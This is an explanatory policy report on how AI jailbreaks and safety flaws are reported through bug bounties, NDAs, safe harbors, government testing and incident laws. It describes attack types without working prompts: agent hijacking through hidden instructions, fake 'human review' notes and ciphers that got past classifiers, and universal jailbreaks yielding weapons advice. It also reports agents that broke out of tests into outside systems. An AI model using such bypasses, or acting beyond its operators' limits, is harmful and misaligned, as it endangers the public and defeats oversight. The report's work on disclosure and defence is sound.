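Google has explained its exclusion of jailbreaks more fully than its competitors have. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives several reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes the harm to other users hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, and it may be impossible to stop them all.

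These are good arguments against paying for every jailbreak, but they are weaker against a bounty like OpenAI's. A jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen can harm many people who never used the model. A fixed set of questions lets the company measure severity, and requiring a single technique to work on all of them excludes most of the infinite supply of jailbreaks. Duplicates remain a problem, since Anthropic pays only for "novel" jailbreaks and has to decide which ones qualify.

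Google said in the same post that it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify them. But the dedicated AI bounty it launched in October 2025 still excluded jailbreaks, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. This time Google's reason was that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It asked people to report them through its products instead.

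The most detailed criticism of these arrangements is an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers by Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave. They tried Google's two reporting tools, a thumbs-down button beside each answer with a label for unsafe content, and a form for unlawful content with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither had a place to describe the technique that produced the answer, so a biologist could report one dangerous reply but not explain how to get more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also disputed that repairs take so long, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

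#### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that jailbreaks were still outside Meta's programme a year later.

SpaceXAI has an address for jailbreak reports. In a contact file for security researchers that was valid until June 2026, xAI offered up to $20,000 for security bugs and directed jailbreak reports to a separate safety inbox. The company promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to "take every report seriously".

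In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that inbox to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have read the report and quietly fixed the problem, but he had no way to know. One unanswered report doesn't establish how the company handles others, but a report of that kind should have been a high priority.

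### After signing the NDA

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that the NDAs for the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties have no end date. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without its consent. A researcher whose technique stopped working within a week could therefore still be unable to mention it years later. She also couldn't tell a government agency about it unless the company agreed or the law overrode the contract.

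Her right to warn another company is unclear as well. Suppose one prompt works on both Claude and ChatGPT, and she submits it to Anthropic first. Read literally, Anthropic's terms would require her to get its permission before telling OpenAI. If she had discovered the prompt on ChatGPT before she joined, she might argue that it was hers to report, but few people would want to risk a legal dispute over it. Anthropic reserves the right to use, share or publish her submission indefinitely.

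The two critics also object that the companies grade the reports themselves. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to decide that a successful jailbreak wasn't quite universal, or that the answers weren't detailed enough. The participant hasn't seen the rubric and can't appeal to anyone independent or describe the dispute in public. Gleave's experience suggests that good contacts give researchers only limited influence. He writes that companies listen to his organisation but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

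A company has some reasons to grade fairly. It needs skilled people to keep looking for flaws, and they will stop if it gains a reputation for not paying. It can also still fix a flaw that it gave a low grade. But neither of these helps an outsider judge how serious the flaw was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. Companies could explain in the rubric how much detail counts as dangerous without including the secret questions.

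Both authors work in red teaming and would benefit from some of the changes they recommend, including paid programmes and looser NDAs. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. But they also have direct experience of the companies' reporting channels that few others can write about. The terms they criticise are on the companies' websites, so anyone can check that part of their case.

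Their evidence that the NDAs drive people away is weaker. They cite mostly critical comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum, including one from someone interested in the work who thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". These comments can't show how many capable researchers stayed away, or how many joined and were content with the terms.

### Would an embargo be enough?

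Anthropic says the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality, but that doesn't explain why a jailbreak has to stay secret after it is fixed. There are better reasons for secrecy. The questions a would-be attacker most needs answered, and the model's answers, are a guide to the hard parts of making a weapon. Details of the filters would help people get past them. A fixed jailbreak may also work again after a small change, as Dropbox found with OpenAI's filter in 2024, or still work on another company's model.

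Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early disclosure could cause serious harm. They would keep the harmful answers and the full prompts under NDA, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a reasonable period has passed. They would also let participants tell governments and other affected companies without waiting for either.

Suppose the biologist reports a jailbreak on 1 March, and the company changes its filter on 20 March. Under a 90-day embargo, she could publish a short account on 30 May that names the model, the general technique, and the dates of the report and the fix. She would keep the questions, answers and working prompt private, so an attacker would learn little. Customers and governments would learn that the filter had failed and that the company took 19 days to fix it.

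The harder case is a jailbreak that still works on 30 May. The researcher can't credibly make the usual threat to publish without a patch, because no responsible person would release a working method for getting help with a biological weapon. She could still announce that a serious jailbreak exists and that the company has known about it for three months. That would put some pressure on the company, but it would also encourage other people to look for the same weakness. If the technique is simple, even a general description could reveal too much, since a skilled reader may be able to reconstruct it from one sentence. In those cases, the technique should probably stay under embargo until the affected companies have blocked it, though the fact that someone reported a serious flaw could come out sooner.

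A time-limited embargo would therefore protect most of what the companies have good reason to keep secret, provided it didn't apply to the weapons information itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the current NDAs are also partly meant to protect companies from embarrassment, which such an embargo would not do.

The companies already accept similar terms for other flaws. OpenAI (2025) asks people who find ordinary security bugs in its products to keep them private while it fixes them, then agrees on a disclosure date with the finder, but this policy excludes jailbreaks. Google requires anyone who wants a reward to give reasonable notice before publishing, but otherwise says "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic lets people publish jailbreaks reported through its newer channel for cyberattack risks once they and the company have agreed on the timing.

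Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because it faced more outside pressure over cyber, not because the risk is smaller. Biological advice, unlike most cyberattack advice, stays dangerous after a fix, which could also explain the difference. But that justifies keeping only the advice secret, and Anthropic's NDA for biology also covers the fact that a particular jailbreak ever worked.

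### Testing without permission

Participants in the private bounties have the company's permission to attack its model, but people working alone usually don't. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of popular AI systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited many of the methods safety researchers use, such as jailbreaking.

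The most immediate risk is losing an account. Longpre and colleagues knew of people whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but described one case in which an artist was testing whether Midjourney copied existing images. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, explanation or refund, and the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. A ban can do far more harm than the loss of a subscription fee to an academic whose other projects depend on the same model.

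They based their broader account of researchers' fears on informal conversations with each other and with colleagues. They acknowledge that this left out people too worried to do the research at all, so it may well understate how many researchers the terms deter. They also say that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules.

#### Hacking and copyright law

In the United States, a company could also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. A company might argue that its terms withdrew authorisation from anyone who tried to bypass its safeguards, although Longpre and colleagues caution that the law is complicated for attacks on AI models. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company could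 claim that its safeguards are such measures.

Other companies have used these laws against security researchers. From generative AI, Longpre and colleagues give the example of a copyright case in which OpenAI responded to a lawsuit by the New York Times partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large commercial claim, so the case doesn't show that it would sue a biologist who reported a jailbreak, but she would have to rely on the company's goodwill.

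Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers only criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing. It also defines the research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include getting a chatbot to produce forbidden text. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, say that HackerOne has urged the department to extend this protection to AI research and has supported an exemption from the copyright rules.

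#### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. The company would also treat the testing as authorised under computer fraud law and waive any terms of use that forbid the research. In return, the researcher would report flaws promptly, respect people's privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

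The second promise, called a technical safe harbor, protects researchers' accounts. A promise not to sue doesn't help much if a researcher loses access halfway through a project. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, review applications for access independently, and restore accounts suspended by mistake. It could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, so that people without connections at the company would have a fairer chance.

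Under this proposal, a person would have to show afterwards that she had followed the rules, so a criminal who used the model's answers to hurt people could not gain protection by claiming to be a researcher. The promise not to block researchers' accounts is harder to keep, because a company that sees a stranger asking about pathogens has to decide at once whether to block her. Longpre and colleagues suggest reviewing some researchers in advance and offering the rest a proper appeal.

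They also argue that the company should not be the only one to decide what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves in their existing security policies, so either company could withdraw its promise to researchers whenever it disliked their findings. Only governments could protect anyone from prosecution for producing illegal material, such as sexual images of children.

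OpenAI extended its safe harbor to cover some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced standard safe harbor wording that any company using its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's earlier safe harbor for security research. The wording covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone what good faith means or withdraw the protection retroactively.

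According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide, new programmes include the older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change what a programme covers, so a company could promise not to sue people who test its AI systems and still have no bounty or reporting channel for the jailbreaks they find.

The proposed safe harbor would let a researcher publish after about 90 days. The private bounties give her permission to test, free access at Anthropic and perhaps $50,000 from OpenAI, but no date when she can discuss her findings publicly.

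### Fear of creating a record

Even a company that doesn't want to punish researchers may be reluctant to hear from them. Under negligence law, a person harmed by a product can claim compensation if the company failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this liability can discourage AI companies from investigating or documenting their models' risks, because the records might later help someone sue them.

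Barton-Cooper and Gleave apply this argument to jailbreak reports and suggest that it may partly explain the silence they encountered. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism. That is good evidence that liability worries AI companies, but not that it affects how they respond to jailbreak reports, since understaffed safety teams would produce the same silence.

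Ignoring a report may not help the company much. Barton-Cooper has a copy of his report to xAI and an automated reply confirming receipt. If someone later used the same jailbreak to hurt people, a lawyer could use those emails to argue that the company knew about the danger and did nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often excuse a company that could not have foreseen how someone would misuse its product, and a detailed warning makes that defence harder. A company that thought only about lawsuits might therefore do better to have no inbox for jailbreaks.

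*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation can both improve safety and reduce developers' costs. US courts judge negligence partly by what counts as reasonable practice, so a company that can show it received a report, tested it and changed its filter within two weeks has evidence in its favour. Such records help most when a company acts on the reports it receives, and would be damaging to one that had a hundred serious reports and fixed nothing.

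Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could change the incentive by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or by treating such work as evidence that a company was not negligent. They also raise the possibility of strict liability for some kinds of risk, which would make a company pay for harm however careful it had been. The company would then gain less from not knowing about a jailbreak, because ignorance would no longer be a defence.

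## Governments as recipients of reports

A company that learns of a universal jailbreak in its model usually has no legal duty to tell a government. The EU and California require developers to report certain serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but most of these duties begin only after injury or damage has occurred. Before then, governments learn about flaws mainly by testing models with the companies' agreement.

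Two public bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, do most of this testing. The American body is part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. An executive order then required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov reported. The body is now CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing, which it arranges through voluntary agreements.

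### Testing by invitation

The fullest public accounts of this testing come from the companies. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both describe what the two government bodies found in the companies' systems.

The testers had far more access than a customer or bounty hunter has. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI switched off account bans and some other defences during the tests so AISI could attack one part of the system at a time.

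Anthropic gave both bodies early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the live scores its classifiers gave to each message. The scores are a large advantage because they let a tester see when a new wording has come closer to working, for example when the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, even if the model still refuses.

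With this much access, the testers could find flaws that an ordinary attacker would probably miss, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its count of AISI's reports is therefore a poor measure of how exposed ChatGPT was to criminals, though it gives a better idea of how many weaknesses a company's own staff can overlook when they test a system.

### Two bugs and a hijacked agent

The fastest fix described in either account was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer to carry out tasks for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and attacked the released version in July 2025.

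Its team found two new software vulnerabilities but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, the use of hidden instructions to take over an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

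CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The attack's 50% success rate probably made the report easy to confirm, since an analyst who tried it five times had a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. The attack also needed several weaknesses together, so fixing one of them may have been enough to stop it, though OpenAI hasn't said which part it changed.

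### Repairs to the safeguards

AISI's work with OpenAI took much longer, beginning in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again, and the two met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers.

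| Company | What the testers found | What the company did | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Software bugs combined with agent hijacking | Fixed the attack | One business day |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks against its monitoring | Used them to measure and improve the monitoring | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Product settings that let harmful content avoid moderation | Changed the settings | Not stated |
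| Anthropic | False notes, such as a claim of human review, that got past a classifier | Patched the weakness | Not stated |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Redesigned the safeguards | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Requests written in ciphers or with substituted characters | Improved detection | Not stated |

Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. It could have blocked only the one jailbreak, as OpenAI first did with the prompt that extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023. Frequent contact with AISI and CAISI probably made the redesign easier, because they could keep testing it, whereas an academic team often moves on to something else after publishing its paper.

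OpenAI reports that AISI considered the company's safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak against the complete system had become difficult, and an attacker developing one would have set off many warnings and probably been banned. But in December 2025 AISI reported that every system it had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

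The companies chose which examples to publish, and neither described a finding that it disputed or couldn't fix. Still, they released more about the government tests than the Frontier Model Forum's members have about the flaws they report to one another. The AI Security Institute says it tests models partly to help developers and partly to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks, so a minister can hear about a weakness that the company never makes public.

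### British advice on running an inbox

In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also published *From bugs to bypasses*, which advises companies that want reports from outsiders and considers how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure can be adapted to AI safeguards. Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote it with the NCSC's technical director for the security of AI research, identified only as Kate S.

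They welcomed the new bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They hoped such programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage a culture of responsible disclosure. Their main recommendations were practical:

- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success
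- look for weaknesses internally and deal with them before inviting outsiders
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation

Rich Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to xAI and got only an automated reply. With an identifier for the report, he could at least have asked what had happened to it, and a second company could have referred to the same case.

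The two agencies also warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive. Professional Security noted that a company with poor basic security should improve that first, since it might otherwise mishandle the reports it receives. The agencies also pointed out that a disclosure programme does not in itself make a model safer.

They left hard questions open, including how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used, and how public a programme should be. Their advice was about companies' own programmes, so it did little to make the government a recipient of reports.

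### The American testers lose ground

CAISI expanded its testing in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed it to test models before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

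CAISI's public role then shrank. The Commerce Department removed the description of those agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI was also only peripherally involved in the decision to impose export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

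Transformer also compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models. They list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, because companies choose what to include and CAISI can do some of its testing in classified settings. The public can only learn about CAISI's findings from the companies, because CAISI's own reports are blocked.

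Funding may explain part of the difference. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it still had no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared its findings might be softened to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and funding.

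### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave other agencies a larger role. Agencies had 60 days to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

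The scheme applies only to "covered frontier models", a status that depends on how good a model is at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A model that gave unusually good advice about pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Developers don't have to take part, and the order rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It also doesn't require developers to hand over a list of known flaws. Government testers might well find a jailbreak during those 30 days, but the company could withhold a report it had already received from a researcher.

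CAISI doesn't appear in the order, although the head of NIST, its parent agency, is among the officials to be consulted. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told Axios that the centre's absence was "hard to ignore" (Axios' *AI+ Government*).

### Gold Eagle is for software bugs

The order also created a clearinghouse, which the government launched in July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. It handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not flaws in AI models, though people have called it an AI vulnerability clearinghouse.

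The missing permission check in the clinic's document program would be a suitable case for Gold Eagle if an AI model had found it. The clearinghouse could confirm the bug, check whether someone had already reported it, and help get the patch to hospitals. It could not take a report of a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, because the order limits it to "software vulnerabilities" and their patches.

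The White House (2026) named the Treasury and CISA among the agencies behind the project. People submit reports through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC used in 2025 to deal with seven AI companies over two jailbreaks. In its guidance, CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure as well, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. A researcher can therefore still try to report a jailbreak there as a case outside the project.

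CISA may have legal authority to accept some reports of vulnerabilities in AI models. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes a statute that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A jailbreak arguably fits that definition if a model's safeguards count as a security control. But CISA's authority concerns vulnerabilities related to critical infrastructure, and it isn't obvious that those in a consumer chatbot qualify.

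Gold Eagle could make this route slower. Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC couldn't afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for review, and jailbreak reports would presumably be in the same queue as thousands of software bugs.

Moussouris also warned that collecting so many unpatched flaws in one place creates a "juicy target" for hackers. She still saw value in a clearinghouse that validated reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Other experts were less convinced, including Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security company Corridor. He said that the private sector was doing the job well and that Congress had already given CISA the task of raising awareness.

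### When an agent acts on its own

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests and reached other organisations' systems. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

The practices introduce the term "SI control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and, in doing so, breaks the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders as examples. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

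The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies say developers should first warn anyone whose systems an AI agent compromised and make any reports the law already requires. The agencies then ask developers to voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Developers should also tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

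Most jailbreaks fall outside this scheme because of the word "uninstructed". If an attacker's hidden text tells an agent to empty a bank account, the agencies count that text as an instruction, even though it didn't come from the agent's operator. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get a weapons recipe is also instructing the model. The distinction makes sense for studying agents that depart from their task without an attacker's involvement, but it leaves out the flaws that most researchers report.

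TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026. About half affected an outside party. Reporting was slow. OpenAI told Australia about one incident 84 days after the breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm another. The article criticizes the practices as written for the laboratories and too little help to their victims.

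Although the practices are voluntary, the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A company that ignored them might have to explain why in a negligence case.

### A promised standard

President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. It followed a meeting at which leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations.

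Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the new AI task force, said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting for AI developers (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). He spoke after news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

The task force has also described reporting and fixing such incidents as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News, relaying an account by Axios in *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, notes that nobody has specified how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that failed to report. On 12 November the task force was still discussing progress towards national reporting standards, according to CNA.

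The companies met government officials again in early December. They said they wanted the independent committee that will review compliance with the accord to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). No reporting standard had appeared by the December meeting. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but it hasn't become law.

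Companies that share information voluntarily also depend on a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims. The law covers information about cyber threats, and CNA reported that it was due to expire in December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, a company would need legal advice on whether a biology jailbreak counts as a cyber threat.

### Three laws with deadlines

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest of the binding reporting duties. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission has been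 able to fine developers that breach these duties since 2 August 2026.

The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the EU's Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

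Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Californian definition is narrow. It covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No injury or damage is required only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic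 risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. After amendments agreed with the governor, its definition of an incident closely follows California's.

### One jailbreak under each rule

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, when all three laws will be in force, a biologist sends a large American developer a universal jailbreak that gets its model to give expert advice on making a biological weapon. Nobody has misused the jailbreak.

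| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Must the developer report this jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Not as an incident, but it may have to update its safety report |
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
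| October 2026 practices | Developer to CAISSI and the NSA | None | No, they are voluntary and cover uninstructed actions |
| Gold Eagle | Participants, through VINCE | None | No, it is voluntary and covers software bugs |

In Europe, a different part of the Code may provide an exception. Companies that sign the Code give the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They have to update the report if they have reason to believe this explanation no longer holds. A jailbreak that reliably defeats the biology safeguards could meet that test. But the developer is the first to judge whether it does, and might decide that nothing important had changed if it blocked the jailbreak within a few days.

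The biologist has no duty to tell a government either. She could choose to, though if she submitted the jailbreak through Anthropic's private bounty, the NDA might prevent her.

Suppose the developer learns on 10 June that someone used the jailbreak to make a toxin, killing one person and seriously injuring two. Under the Code, its first report to the AI Office is due by 20 June. It probably still wouldn't have to report to California or New York, because three victims are far fewer than 50. If the toxin had seriously injured 60 people, the developer would have to report to New York by 13 June and to California by 25 June.

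Extending these duties to every unused jailbreak would be unworkable. One contest in 2025 produced about 62,000 successful attacks, and no office could usefully read a report on each. A duty covering only universal jailbreaks that produce expert-level help with a weapon capable of mass casualties would be easier to defend. These jailbreaks are rare enough that OpenAI and Anthropic offer tens of thousands of dollars for one.

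New York came close to such a rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of a model's technical controls as an incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer could have disputed whether the biologist's jailbreak was a critical failure, but it would have had to consider the question within 72 hours. The amendments removed that wording before the law took effect.

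## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive told US government officials about it, though the company had no legal duty to do so. By the next evening, Anthropic had switched the model off for all customers worldwide, and it stayed off for 18 days.

The government considered the jailbreak a national security threat, while Anthropic considered it minor. Amazon's paper on it was not public, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to judge the two accounts largely from press reports, many of which rely on unnamed sources.

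### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers that block requests resembling cyberattack work.

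According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), these classifiers block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and a wide range of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin. A jailbreak can get the model to answer a request in the safety margin without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as this minor type.

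Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, but that someone probably would eventually. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 describes a jailbreak that AISI developed within hours for single exchanges. AISI extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

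### From Amazon to the White House

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 15 June | Talks in Washington end with the controls still in place |
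| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), in Fortune, gives the fullest account of who told whom. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the new model, and Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

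Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a slightly different account, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to a government request for feedback. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, wrote that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model at the government's request or on its own initiative. Amazon has declined to discuss it. If officials had asked for the tests, Amazon could hardly have kept the result from them while Anthropic worked on a fix.

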